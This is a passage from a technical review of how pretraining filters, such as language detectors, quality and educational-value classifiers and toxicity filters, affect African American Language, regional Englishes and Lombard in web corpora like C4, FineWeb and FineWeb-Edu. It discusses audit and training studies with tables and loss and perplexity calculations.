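Unfamiliar spellings can lower the score of a longer text too. If eight of the twenty fragments came from spellings such as "sholl" and favored the rival by the same ratio, the score would fall to 0.84. The text would pass a threshold of 0.65 but fail one of 0.99. Grammar affects the score much less, as with classifiers that count words. So a detector is more likely to reject African American Language (AAL) spelled as it sounds than AAL in standard spelling.

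The popular fastText detector instead averages numerical representations of a page's words and letter sequences, then converts the average into a probability for each language. Evidence doesn't accumulate with length in the same way, but one odd word counts for more in a short message. Code-switching, or moving between languages in the same text, also lowers the English score. When half a page is in Spanish, the detector may split the probability between English and Spanish, leaving English below the threshold.

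Researchers noticed the problem on Twitter before developers were filtering web crawls for large language models. Blodgett and colleagues showed in 2016 that off-the-shelf language detectors performed worse on tweets associated with African Americans than on those associated with white people. In *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017), Blodgett and O'Connor noted that the tools misclassified African Americans' messages as non-English more often, and described language identification as a crucial first step for any later analysis. A company measuring opinion in English-language tweets, for example, would never see the messages its detector had rejected. Jurgens, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky argued the same year that detectors systematically missed people who wrote in minority dialects or mixed languages, and built one designed for more varied text.

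The survey *Natural Language Processing for Dialects of a Language* (2024) also attributes such errors to the differences between dialects and the standard form. Tweets are a hard case, however, and the gap may be smaller on web pages, which usually give the detector more text.

### Matching pages to the people who made them

Web pages rarely describe their authors, but many sites have a page about whoever runs them. Lucy and colleagues searched 24 Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2023 for web addresses containing "about", "about-me", "about-us" or "bio". They paired each self-description with one random page from the same site, then ran the filters on the random page.

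The researchers sorted the self-descriptions into 50 topics by vocabulary. About three quarters of the sites belonged to organizations and the rest to individuals. To find out what the individuals called themselves, the researchers labeled 1,000 sentences by hand and trained a language model to pick out the roles that people claimed, such as "designer" or "mother". A simple word search would also have picked up the roles of customers mentioned on a site. The model found at least one role on 77.7% of individuals' pages.

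A program identified countries by matching place names to a geographic database, using the surrounding text to distinguish Alexandria in Virginia from Alexandria in Egypt. Each site received the country that its self-description mentioned most. This gave a country to 63% of sites, nearly half of them American. In a hand check of 200 pages, about 79% of the sites with a country came from or operated in the one the program had chosen.

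Four of the ten filters were GPT-3-style classifiers that differed only in their reference corpus. A fifth used a small language model trained on Wikipedia and favored predictable, low-perplexity pages. The sixth applied DeepMind's Gopher rules. The other four were the language detectors fastText, CLD2, CLD3 and langdetect.

Lucy and colleagues applied DeepMind's thresholds for the Gopher rules. For the other filters, they simulated a lenient policy that removes the lowest-scoring tenth of pages and a strict one that keeps only the highest-scoring tenth. CLD2 and langdetect gave so many pages identical scores that the lenient policy removed 5.2% and 8.7%, respectively. The lenient cutoff for fastText was 0.68, close to the 0.65 that *Olmo 3* uses, so the fastText results are a fair guide to what a real pipeline might remove.

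### Fashion shops, lawyers and sopranos

The Gopher rules removed 47% of pages from fashion sites and 42% from furniture and jewelry sites, but 19% from legal sites. Among occupations, the rate was 42% for jewelry designers and 16% for counsellors. The rate varied much less by region, from 31% for Eastern Asia to 26% for Northern Europe.

Length was the most common reason for removal. A third of fashion pages fell outside the permitted length, usually because they were too short, and a quarter contained too much repetition. When the researchers read low-scoring pages from shopping topics, they found lists of product names and specifications that had probably accompanied pictures. The extraction program keeps only text, so a dress shop's page that communicates well through photographs can be left with only a few words.

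The next table gives the topic that each scoring filter most often placed in its highest and lowest tenths. If a filter ignored topic, every figure would be about 10%. The table omits CLD2 and langdetect because of their tied scores.

| Filter | Most favored topic | Least favored topic |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier: GPT-3's mix | News, 27% | Homes, 21% |
| Classifier: pages linked from Reddit | News, 32% | Real estate, 20% |
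| Classifier: pages Wikipedia cites | News, 28% | Blogs, 21% |
| Classifier: Wikipedia | Research, 26% | Cleaning and repair, 22% |
| Wikipedia perplexity | Law, 24% | Fashion, 24% |
| fastText detector | Blogs, 22% | Fashion, 21% |
| CLD3 detector | Cleaning and repair, 22% | Fashion, 19% |

Some filters scored the same groups' pages very differently. The Wikipedia classifier put a third of sopranos' pages in its top tenth, while fastText put 14% of them in its bottom tenth, perhaps because the pages list operas and venues with foreign names. The pattern reversed for people who called themselves "mummy", whose chatty writing is clearly English but doesn't look much like an encyclopedia. FastText put 29% of their pages in its top tenth, and the Wikipedia classifier put 18% in its bottom tenth.

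Two filters that both used Wikipedia as their reference corpus scored topics quite differently. Across topics, the average scores of the Wikipedia classifier and the Wikipedia perplexity filter had a correlation of only 0.38, while the perplexity filter's correlation with fastText was 0.86. A developer who says only that a corpus "resembles Wikipedia" therefore leaves out the choice of filtering method, which greatly affects which pages are kept.

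Individuals' pages did better overall than organizations' pages, contrary to the researchers' hypothesis. They had expected organizations to score higher because organizations can pay editors and earlier work suggested that people consider colloquial language less desirable. The Gopher rules removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organizations' pages, and most filters still favored individuals within the same topic. Organizations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive. This is evidence against the idea that filters simply reward professional editing, although people who build a website and describe themselves on it may write more formally than people chatting on a message board.

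All five quality filters that produce scores tended to score pages slightly higher when the people who wrote them had more prestigious jobs. The correlations were between 0.17 and 0.23, and even the strongest explains only about 5% of the variation between occupations. The language detectors showed no significant relationship with prestige. Much of the effect may come from subject matter, since pages from favored occupations usually scored even higher when they used more of the occupation's own vocabulary.

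### Why Asian pages score lower as English

CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Subject matter explains part of this gap, because 29% of the Eastern Asian sites were about manufacturing and equipment, a low-scoring topic.

Lucy and colleagues fitted regressions to separate the effect of region from those of topic, page length and whether the site belonged to an individual. The table gives the estimated differences, measured in standard deviations of each filter's score. The first column compares Asia with Africa, and the second gives the estimated effect of being in one of five core English-speaking countries (the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand).

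| Filter | Asia | Core English-speaking country |
|---|---|---|
| fastText | −0.15 | +0.11 |
| CLD2 | −0.16 | +0.10 |
| CLD3 | −0.17 | +0.07 |
| langdetect | −0.07 | +0.05 |
| Wikipedia perplexity | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Classifier: GPT-3's mix | 0.00 | −0.15 |
| Classifier: pages linked from Reddit | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Classifier: pages Wikipedia cites | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Classifier: Wikipedia | +0.02 | −0.17 |

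These coefficients imply that a page from India would score about 0.19 standard deviations lower on fastText than a similar American page. The four classifiers, by contrast, gave slightly lower scores to pages from the core English-speaking countries. A developer worried about Indian or Singaporean English should examine the language detector before the quality classifier.

The effects are modest, and the regressions explain only a small share of the variation in scores, from under 1% for CLD2 to 17.5% for fastText. National wealth does not seem to explain the pattern. The researchers found no significant link between a country's scores and its gross domestic product after they excluded China, an outlier with a large economy and low scores.

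Low-scoring regions had more paragraphs that the detectors classed as non-English. Some of these were English paragraphs full of local names for people, places or products. Others were in another language because the author had switched languages or added a translation. Most pipelines score the page as a whole, so a Polish translation below an English article can cause both to be discarded. Scoring paragraphs separately would keep the article, but very short paragraphs contain little evidence of their language.

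The study cannot show how any of the ten filters treat AAL. It measured neither dialect nor race, which few people state on such pages. All the pages had already scored above 0.5 for English on fastText, so the sample excluded the writing that this detector handles worst. The basketball thread would probably not have qualified either, because its many authors post on a site that somebody else describes. The researchers also tested each filter alone, while a real pipeline would apply them in sequence.

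### Regions in a finished corpus

Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026), in *FineWeb-CLaR*, counted documents by region after filtering. They searched the web addresses of all 30.9 billion documents in the FineWeb and FineWeb2 corpora for signs of a country, such as ".de" or "/uk/", and labeled about a quarter of the documents this way. The largest language-region group was British English, with 1.33 billion documents, probably because British sites often use ".uk" while American ones use ".com", which does not indicate a country.

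Among English documents, 719 million were labeled as Oceania and 66.5 million as the Caribbean. Only 3.6 million Caribbean documents were in the region's other main languages, although most people there speak Spanish, French or Haitian Creole. Some of the English pages may be for tourists or foreign companies. Al Ghussin and colleagues warn that a label does not identify an author's location, and even their most confident labels matched the region stated in the page's code only 41% of the time.

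These counts help find gaps in the finished corpus, but they cannot show which filters caused the gaps. To find that out, somebody would have to label the same crawl before and after each filtering step.

### Lombard and the opposite mistake

For small languages, detectors often accept text they should reject. Lombard has about 3.5 million speakers in northern Italy and southern Switzerland. Many Italians dismiss it as a dialect of Italian, and it has no single official spelling. For *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, Signoroni and Rychlý (2026) had a native speaker read 100 random examples from each of several corpora labeled as containing Lombard.

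HPLT 3.0 lists 1.6 million Lombard documents, but only 12% of a sample of 100 was usable. With a sample that small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 20%. Much of the rest was in neighboring languages such as Romansh, Ladin and Piedmontese. Another collection, NLLB, has 8.7 million supposed Lombard-English sentence pairs, but 99% of its sample was unusable. As with AAL, false matches can outnumber real ones because Lombard is so rare.

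The remaining Lombard text was also skewed toward some varieties. In HPLT 3.0, spelling systems associated with Western Lombard, the branch that includes Milanese, accounted for 91% of the valid text, and Eastern systems for 3%. CulturaX appeared to show the opposite, with 98% in Eastern spelling, but 93% of its sample was boilerplate, nearly all of it bot-written Wikipedia stubs about towns and stations. A corpus can thus over-represent a vernacular's own prestige varieties. The audit does not show that detectors caused this imbalance, because Western speakers may write more online.

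### English standards of quality in other languages

Developers have also begun to apply English quality classifiers to other languages. Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, used a language model to translate about five million documents from 100 languages into English. They scored the translations with two existing English classifiers, one of which rates educational value. They then trained a small network to predict those scores from the original text, so that it could score new pages without translating them.

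Keeping the top tenth of pages in each language improved their models. At one billion parameters, average benchmark accuracy rose from 38.5% without a quality classifier to 41.4% with the adapted educational classifier, about the same as the 41.2% from the best existing multilingual classifier.

Sabolčec and colleagues also checked whether their method introduced an English-centered bias. On a test of cultural knowledge, an eight-billion-parameter model trained on their selection scored 61.6%, compared with 61.4% for one trained on the existing multilingual classifier's selection. The score was 59.3% when the network had learned only from English documents. They conclude that adaptation does not itself introduce regional or cultural bias, provided that the English classifier is unbiased. Because they compared their method with another quality filter, the test could not reveal a bias that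 both filters share. It also measured knowledge of facts about places such as Brazil, not the ability to handle the way people write in a Brazilian chat group.

Translation could raise or lower the scores of dialect text. An English translation may remove signs of the dialect, so that the English classifier scores mainly the content. But the translating model may mistranslate the dialect into garbled English that scores badly. The study prompted the model to keep the original style and typos, and did not test dialects separately.

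The network gave lower scores to text in languages missing from its training data, although it still distinguished encyclopedia-style articles from ordinary web pages. Selecting the top tenth within each language keeps those lower scores from putting a whole language at a disadvantage, but it does not protect a variety that shares a label with a more prestigious one. Eastern Lombard pages, for example, would compete with Western Lombard pages for the same places.

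## Educational-value filters and the audit of African American Language

Many newer quality filters select pages for what a reader could learn from them rather than for their likeness to Wikipedia. In FineWeb-Edu, the best-known corpus built this way, an audit labeled about one in 110,000 documents as African American Language (AAL), compared with about one in 3,300 in its parent corpus, FineWeb. Such labels may be unreliable, however. When AAL speakers in the audit read a sample of C4 pages labeled as AAL, they found AAL features in fewer than half.

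### How a language model grades a web page

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data, built both corpora. FineWeb contains 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, which the developers filtered with rules and a language detector. To select from it, as *The FineWeb Datasets* explains, they had Meta's Llama 3 model grade 460,000 random pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching schoolchildren. The prompt awards one point at a time:

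1. The page has some basic information on an educational topic, even among adverts.
2. It covers matter relevant to education, but perhaps superficially or in an "incoherent writing style".
3. It is coherent and introduces key concepts from a school curriculum.
4. It resembles a textbook chapter, with "a clear and consistent writing style".
5. It is outstanding, thorough, easy to follow and free of anything non-educational.

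Llama 3 had to write a justification of up to 100 words before giving each grade. The developers specified grade-school and middle-school knowledge to keep the model from favoring highly technical pages, such as research abstracts.

Although the prompt does not mention grammar or standard English, what counts as coherent or clear depends on Llama 3. If the model treats a missing copula as a mistake, an explanation of fractions in AAL could lose its third or fourth point. The basketball thread would probably fail in any dialect, because it teaches nothing on a school curriculum.

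Running Llama 3 on all of FineWeb would have cost too much, so the developers trained a small classifier to copy its grades. An existing model turns each page $x$ into a list of numbers, $e(x)$. A linear regression on 410,000 of the graded pages then finds the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that best reproduce the grades:

$$\hat{s}(x)=w\cdot e(x)+b$$

The developers rounded the result to a whole number and kept pages that scored at least 3, the threshold that gave the best balance across their benchmarks. They tested the classifier on the remaining 50,000 or so graded pages, where its F1 score was 82%. This score measures only agreement with Llama 3. It combines the share of accepted pages that Llama 3 had graded 3 or higher with the share of all pages graded 3 or higher that the classifier accepted.

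FineWeb-Edu contains 1.3 trillion tokens, just under 9% of FineWeb. It has a larger share of pages on teaching and history than FineWeb does, and a smaller share of pages on entertainment, business and travel.

The grades also depend on presentation. For *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia while preserving their information. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, with increases in all 26 subject areas they checked. About 6% of the pages went from failing to passing, a large share for a filter that normally keeps about 9% of the text. Style may not explain the whole increase, because rewriting can also improve a page's organization, which the grading prompt explicitly rewards.

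The two researchers also asked students to grade 100 pages using the same prompt, and the students' grades averaged 0.77 points lower than the language model's. But the researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller. They did not test dialect. A more direct test for AAL would compare the classifier's scores for the same lesson written in AAL and in standard English.

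### Instructions and Reddit explanations

The other influential filter of 2024 comes from *DataComp-LM* (DCLM), which compared ways of selecting training data. Its classifier is closer to GPT-3's, since it scores pages by their words and pairs of neighboring words, but it uses a different reference corpus. Half of its roughly 400,000 training documents were ordinary web pages. The "good" half came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with replies, and from popular posts on Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

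The researchers kept the highest-scoring 10% of the pages that reached the classifier. After this and the earlier steps, about 1.4% of the original 200 billion documents remained. They chose this reference corpus over a GPT-3-style mix, and a 10% cutoff over 15% or 20%, because the resulting models did better on benchmarks. They also found that human judgments of quality were of little use in finding good training data, so "quality" in DCLM means whatever raises benchmark scores. They list fairness among the things they did not evaluate.

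Reddit explanations are more conversational than Wikipedia, so this classifier may penalize casual writing less than GPT-3's did. But an argument about a referee still doesn't look much like an explanation or a reply to an instruction. Developers also choose how much text the classifier removes. *The Common Pile v0.1* adapted it for a very lenient filter.

### Rewriting weak pages

Strict filters leave developers short of text, so some now have a language model paraphrase web pages in Wikipedia-like prose and train on the paraphrases. Maini and colleagues described the method in *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), and Nvidia used it for its Nemotron-CC corpus. According to Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, both projects rewrote only pages that had already been through filtering, and neither set explicit limits on what the model could change. *From Data to Device* applies a similar idea to German.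 Its educational classifier put 53% of the corpus in the lowest band, and the developers rewrote pages that scored just below a good grade.

A model that follows such an instruction will remove most dialect. It might turn "Sue be singing" into "Sue often sings", which keeps the information but deletes an example of habitual *be*. If it misinterprets the construction, it might write "Sue is singing", which is standard English but changes the meaning.

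Published measurements of how educational-value filters affect dialect in a corpus are hard to find. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) tests a related case, whether people's drafts vary less in complexity after language models polish them. The polished texts stayed close to the originals in meaning, so a developer who checked only that paraphrases preserve meaning would not notice if they had lost the original dialect.

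Rewriting a page reduces the AAL a model sees only when the paraphrase replaces an original that would have stayed in the corpus. If a filter would have deleted the page, the rewritten version adds information without removing any AAL the model would have seen.

### Counting AAL in twelve corpora

Deas and colleagues ran the dialect-alignment classifier on 12 mostly English corpora and counted the documents for which AAL was the most likely label. They used a 250-gigabyte sample of each of the four largest corpora. The table shows the results beside a rough description of each corpus. It lists C4 with and without the blocklist, and omits two mixtures made for Olmo models, in which AAL was the most likely label for 0.02% and 0.03% of documents.

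| Corpus | Main selection method | Labeled AAL |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | Light filtering | 0.18% |
| RefinedWeb | Rules | 0.12% |
| Dolma | Rules and toxicity filters | 0.12% |
| C4 without the blocklist | Rules | 0.11% |
| The Pile (public parts) | Mixed sources, GPT-3-style classifier for web pages | 0.08% |
| C4 | Rules and blocklist | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | Stricter rules | 0.03% |
| DCLM | Rules, instruction and Reddit classifier | 0.01% |
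| OpenWebText | Pages linked from Reddit | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | Wikipedia-likeness classifier and other filters | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | FineWeb plus educational classifier | 0.0009% |

The top figure of 0.18% is uncertain. Its margin of error is ±0.09 percentage points, and the published counts for the sample (684,099 labeled documents out of 176 million) give 0.39%.

Deas and colleagues compare these shares with the US population, about a tenth of which speaks AAL. We should expect a far smaller share in a web corpus, because many pages come from other countries and AAL speakers publish a lot of their writing in standard English. Comparing the corpora with each other is more informative, since most of them come from the same crawl.

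The cleanest comparison is between FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, because one is a selection from the other. By Bayes' rule, the change in AAL's share gives the survival rate of labeled documents relative to the average document:

$$\frac{P(\text{keep}\mid\text{AAL label})}{P(\text{keep})}=\frac{P(\text{AAL label}\mid\text{keep})}{P(\text{AAL label})}\approx\frac{0.0009\%}{0.03\%}=0.03$$

A document labeled AAL was thus about 3% as likely as an average one to pass the educational filter. C4's blocklist reduced the ratio of AAL to white-aligned pages by 38%. The educational filter had a far larger effect, although it has no blocklist and is not meant to remove offensive text.

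Filters that don't use a classifier can also matter. FineWeb has a quarter of RefinedWeb's share of African American Language, and its developers added rules against pages with many short lines or few lines that end in punctuation. Song lyrics fit that description, so the rules may have removed a lot of hip hop. DCLM applied RefinedWeb's rules and then its own classifier, and its share is less than a tenth of RefinedWeb's. The classifier is the most likely reason for the difference, though the two projects also extracted text and removed duplicates differently.

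### What AAL speakers found in the labeled pages

All of these figures depend on a classifier trained on tweets, so Deas and colleagues had three native AAL speakers check its output on C4. All three had studied or worked in linguistics or language technology. They read 1,054 texts and judged, among other things, whether each contained identifiable features of AAL.

| Classifier's AAL output | C4 documents | Contain AAL features, by human judgment |
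|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| Above 0.9 | 120 | 23.0% |

The classifier was wrong more often at higher scores. A page in AAL usually contains many standard words, which keep its score moderate. Extreme scores are more likely on pages that repeat a few odd tokens. One document of mostly hash marks in rows scored 0.80, and a piece of code scored 0.61.

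Weighting each row by its size gives an overall rate of about 42%. But the table covers only about 60,000 of the 280,604 C4 documents that the audit labeled AAL. The other 220,000 had outputs below 0.5, and the sample included none of them. If the 42% rate applied to those too, AAL would make up about 0.03% of C4 instead of 0.07%. The true share could also be higher, because the classifier misses AAL written in standard spelling.

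The readers also doubted that much of the AAL they did recognize was authentic. They judged 51% of the C4 texts with AAL features unlikely to have been written by a native speaker, and most of those looked machine-generated to them. Others came from forum users exaggerating the dialect or from companies using it to sell things, as in "Ball out by clicking the link below". A music review in another corpus is full of misspellings, and its author mentions "my whyte azz dawgs". Online parody of this kind dates back to at least 1999, when a study cited by Deas and colleagues examined mock Ebonics on the internet.

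These authenticity judgments are fallible. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, raters judged 21% of human-written AAL texts to be unnatural or probably not human. The 51% is well above that, so at least some of the doubt is probably justified.

Hip hop lyrics made up another part of the text. Deas and colleagues looked for runs of 8 to 13 tokens that also occur in a large collection of lyrics. At 8 tokens, 12% of the AAL-labeled documents in C4 had a match, as did nearly 15% in the version without the blocklist. In other corpora, the share with a 13-token match ranged from roughly 2% to 50%. The researchers consider their estimates lower bounds because alternative spellings such as "goin" prevent a match. However, the 8-token estimates could also be too high, because a run of six or seven common words may appear in a song by chance.

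Lyrics are real AAL, often written by native speakers, but they are a performance. A model that got most of its AAL from lyrics would learn much more about how rappers boast than about everyday speech, such as asking a pharmacist a question.

### Stereotypes, and what the blocklist did to grammar

The readers then rated whether each AAL text was appropriate for a language model to produce and whether it reinforced stereotypes. They rated 28.9% of the texts in C4 inappropriate and 24.5% stereotypical, compared with 48.1% and 40.7% in the version without the blocklist. So the blocklist removed a lot of AAL, including a good deal that these speakers didn't want a model to imitate.

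The readers hardly agreed on which texts those were. Deas and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two people agree, $p_o$, with how often they would agree by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two readers each called a quarter of the texts stereotypical at random, they would still agree on 62.5% of them, and kappa would be zero. The actual kappas were 0.75 for whether a text had AAL features and 0.62 for whether a native speaker wrote it, but 0.19 for appropriateness and −0.02 for stereotypes.

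Low agreement is expected, because the researchers deliberately left both terms loosely defined to learn each reader's own view. The 24.5% figure is therefore an average of three people's personal standards, and another three AAL speakers might give a very different number. The finding that AAL speakers object to some of this text is more reliable than any estimate of how much of it they object to.

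Deas and colleagues also used a program that detects 17 grammatical constructions, including habitual *be*, and found that the blocklist made all of them less frequent, but not equally. The missing copula, as in "he running", was the most common feature in the version without the blocklist and much less common in C4. Negative inversion ("don't nobody know") was rare in both, although many AAL speakers use it.

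They suggest that filtering may therefore affect speakers differently by region and class, since these features vary with both. That is possible, but they had no information about who wrote the pages. A simpler explanation is that people who leave out the copula online are often writing lyrics or casual posts, where listed words are also common. In either case, a model trained on C4 learns from AAL text in which the most common grammatical feature of AAL is underrepresented.

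### Sixteen filters compared

The corpus counts combine the effects of many steps, so Deas and colleagues also tested 16 filters separately. These included a language detector, toxicity classifiers, several GPT-3-style classifiers, the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters, and filters that ask a language model about a page directly. The researchers took 235,490 documents from RedPajama-v2 with an AAL output of at least 0.8 and an equal number with a white-aligned output of at least 0.8. To put the filters on a common scale, they measured each score in standard deviations from that filter's average.

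Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the AAL documents lower average scores. These included the language and toxicity filters, as expected from earlier studies. Two of the three exceptions were trained to treat Wikipedia as good text, which is some evidence against the idea that Wikipedia is what makes filters penalize dialect.

The cutoff of 0.8 is a serious problem for this comparison. In C4, only about 30% of documents above that level contained AAL features. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the "AAL" documents in the test were something else, and the average score mixes the two kinds:

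$$\bar z_{\text{labeled}}=0.3\,\bar z_{\text{AAL}}+0.7\,\bar z_{\text{other}}$$

A filter could score real AAL the same as standard English, at 0, but score lists of rappers' names one standard deviation lower. The labeled group would then average −0.7, and the filter would look strongly biased against the dialect even though it isn't. The same mixture might explain the Wikipedia exceptions. Wikipedia has thousands of articles on albums and musicians, so a classifier trained on it may score a page of track titles highly.

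The two groups also differed in average length (510 for the AAL documents and 785 for the white-aligned ones), and the researchers did not match them by topic. They compared average scores, but a real filter applies a cutoff, and two groups with different averages can lose similar shares of pages if the cutoff is lenient.

A classifier's average score can be a poor predictor of what a finished corpus contains, as RedPajama shows. Its developers used one of the two Wikipedia-trained exceptions, whose scores suggest that RedPajama should be relatively rich in AAL. Yet it has the smallest share of any corpus in the table except FineWeb-Edu. Another step in the pipeline must have removed the labeled pages, perhaps a separate filter that keeps text predictable to a model trained on Wikipedia.

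A second experiment avoided most of the labeling problem by using known sources of AAL. Deas and colleagues scored 11,787 passages from CORAAL, a collection of transcribed conversations with AAL speakers, along with 10,000 hip hop lyrics and 50,000 tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the conversations above the other sources, and 12 scored tweets above lyrics. Transcribers mostly use ordinary spelling, so the conversations' higher scores fit the earlier evidence that filters respond more to unusual words and spellings than to grammar. The experiment included no standard English conversations, lyrics or tweets, so it can't show whether AAL scores lower than standard English of the same kind.

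### Whether sources matter more than filters

From this second result, Deas and colleagues argue that sources may influence how AAL appears in a corpus more than filters do. If most filters favor natural conversation but the corpora are full of lyrics and imitation, then the crawl probably contained little conversation to begin with. People rarely post transcripts of their chats on the open web. The AAL-labeled pages in C4 also point this way. Most of those that matched a list of popular sites came from entertainment sites, though only about 5% matched.

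The argument convincingly explains what kind of African American Language (AAL) a corpus contains and why the share is tiny in every corpus. Even the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2 contains well under 1% AAL, and no filter could have left more than the crawl supplied.

It is less convincing about how much AAL remains. If documents labeled as AAL were of average length, FineWeb would contain about 4.5 billion tokens of AAL and FineWeb-Edu about 12 million. These estimates are probably too high, because many labels are wrong, but a drop of that size could determine whether a model sees enough AAL to learn its grammar. Both corpora draw on the same sources, so the filter caused the drop.

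The models show some sign of this. Hugging Face trained otherwise identical models on the two corpora and measured their perplexity on the tweets that Blodgett and colleagues had collected. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports that training on FineWeb-Edu raised perplexity from 247 to 575 for African American-aligned tweets and from 99 to 192 for white-aligned ones. Most of the increase was therefore common to both groups, as one would expect from a filter that removes casual writing, but it was somewhat larger for the African American-aligned tweets.

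Loosening the filters would bring back a mixture of real AAL, lyrics, artist lists and caricature. To get everyday AAL, developers would have to look beyond the usual crawl, and Deas and colleagues recommend choosing sources together with AAL speakers. They also warn that collecting such text without speakers' consent could put their privacy at risk, since the kind of text the web lacks is private conversation.

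## Training experiments that change only the filter

*Dialect vs Demographics* traces the dialect bias of language models to pretraining filters, citing the audit by Deas and colleagues. That audit involved no training, so it can't show whether keeping the removed documents would have changed a model. Testing this requires training the same model on filtered and unfiltered text and comparing the results.

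Two teams published experiments of roughly this kind in 2021, using toxicity labels and measuring the effect on African American Language (AAL). Later experiments have mostly varied quality filters and tested general ability, so they provide only indirect evidence about dialect.

### Loss and perplexity

Most of these experiments report loss, which measures how little probability a model gave to the words that actually came next. For a text of $n$ words to which the model gave probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$:

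$$\text{loss}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i,\qquad \text{perplexity}=e^{\text{loss}}$$

Suppose a model reads "She a teacher" and gives "a" and "teacher" a probability of 1 in 100 each. The average loss per word is 4.61 and the perplexity is 100, as if the model were guessing among 100 equally likely words. Suppose a filter then removes most sentences without a copula from the training data, and the probability of "a" falls to 1 in 400 while that of "teacher" stays the same. The average loss rises to 5.30 and the perplexity to 200.

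Adding 0.69 to the loss doubles the perplexity, whatever the starting value. Changes in loss are therefore fairer than changes in perplexity for comparing two kinds of text when one was harder to begin with. In Hugging Face's comparison of FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, for example, the educational filter raised the loss by 0.85 on AAL tweets and by 0.66 on white-aligned ones.

### DeepMind's models trained on filtered text

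Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on C4, all for the same number of steps. They trained one model on the whole corpus and the others only on pages that Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, scored below 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the pages. These filters are severe because C4 had already been filtered with a blocklist, and only about 0.6% of its pages scored 0.5 or higher.

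The filters reduced toxic output. The researchers gave each model harmless openings and sampled 25 continuations per opening. The unfiltered model produced at least one continuation that Perspective classified as toxic for 44% of the openings, and the most heavily filtered model did so for 17%.

The strictest filter also made the model worse in general. The model's loss on C4 was about the same as for a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered data, and its accuracy at guessing the last word of a story passage fell from 50.1% to 34.9%.

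The unfiltered model had a loss of 5.53 on AAL tweets and 4.77 on white-aligned tweets (perplexities of about 252 and 118). Filtering raised the loss on both, but more on AAL tweets. Welbl and colleagues compared each filtered model with the unfiltered one on the same tweets, so the initial gap can't explain the larger increase on AAL tweets.

This is the best direct evidence that a pretraining filter can put AAL at a further disadvantage, but the experiment had no model trained on a random 22% of the pages. AAL is so rare in C4 that randomly cutting the data to that size might also hurt it more than standard English. Some of the extra loss may therefore come from the smaller dataset rather than from Perspective's bias against the dialect.

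Results for text about different groups of people make the bias explanation more plausible. The model trained on unfiltered data had almost identical losses on Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors (3.414 and 3.412), but filtering raised the loss more for actresses. Among ethnic groups, sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss without filtering and the largest increase with it. Rarity can't easily explain why the loss rose most on the sentences that the model had predicted best.

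The researchers also used tweets as prompts. According to Perspective, the strictly filtered model was still more likely to write something toxic after an AAL tweet (22%) than after a white-aligned one (14%). Human raters, who read 100 continuations for each combination of model and dialect, found no such gap. Their average toxicity scores for the filtered model were 0.02 after AAL tweets and 0.04 after white-aligned ones. Much of the dialect gap in the automatic scores probably comes from Perspective itself.

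Loss can also miss serious bias. Welbl and colleagues prove this for a filter that screens a model's finished replies. If the filter accepts any reply of $n$ words at least a fraction $\epsilon$ of the time, it can raise the loss per word by at most

$$\frac{-\ln\epsilon}{n}$$

If a filter rejected 99% of replies that mention actresses, the loss on 100-word replies would rise by less than 0.05, but a user would immediately notice that actresses were missing. The proof doesn't cover training filters, though the researchers expect similar problems with them. While a large difference in loss is good evidence of bias, a small one is poor evidence that a filter is fair.

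### Detoxifying a finished model

In Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, the model was GPT-2 medium, which OpenAI had already trained. The team tried four ways of making it less toxic:

- They trained it further on comments that crowd workers had labeled harmless.
- They used a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it wrote.
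- They combined its word probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on harmless comments, a method called GeDi.
- They generated ten replies and kept the one that a classifier scored as least toxic.

Only the further training resembles a data filter, and it came after pretraining. The study's advantage over DeepMind's is that its test material paired AAL tweets with standard English versions of the same messages, so topic can't explain the results.

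Perplexity rose more on harmless AAL tweets and on tweets that mentioned minority identities than on harmless tweets in standard English. With the classifier-steering method, for example, it rose 2.1-fold on harmless tweets in standard English and 4.3-fold on tweets that mentioned identities such as "gay" or "Muslim". GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAL as on standard English before detoxification, and almost 400 times as high under strong GeDi steering. The latter ratio is often quoted, but it comes from a second model overriding GPT-2's word choices, and removing pages from a corpus is unlikely to have so large an effect.

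Crowd workers then compared the detoxified models' continuations with the original model's, using 50 prompts in each variety. Quality fell more on AAL prompts, especially in staying on topic. Workers preferred GeDi's continuations for topicality half as often on AAL prompts as on standard ones. Every method except further training made the text less fluent overall. A weakness of this comparison is that workers may have misread some AAL prompts and so misjudged the continuations.

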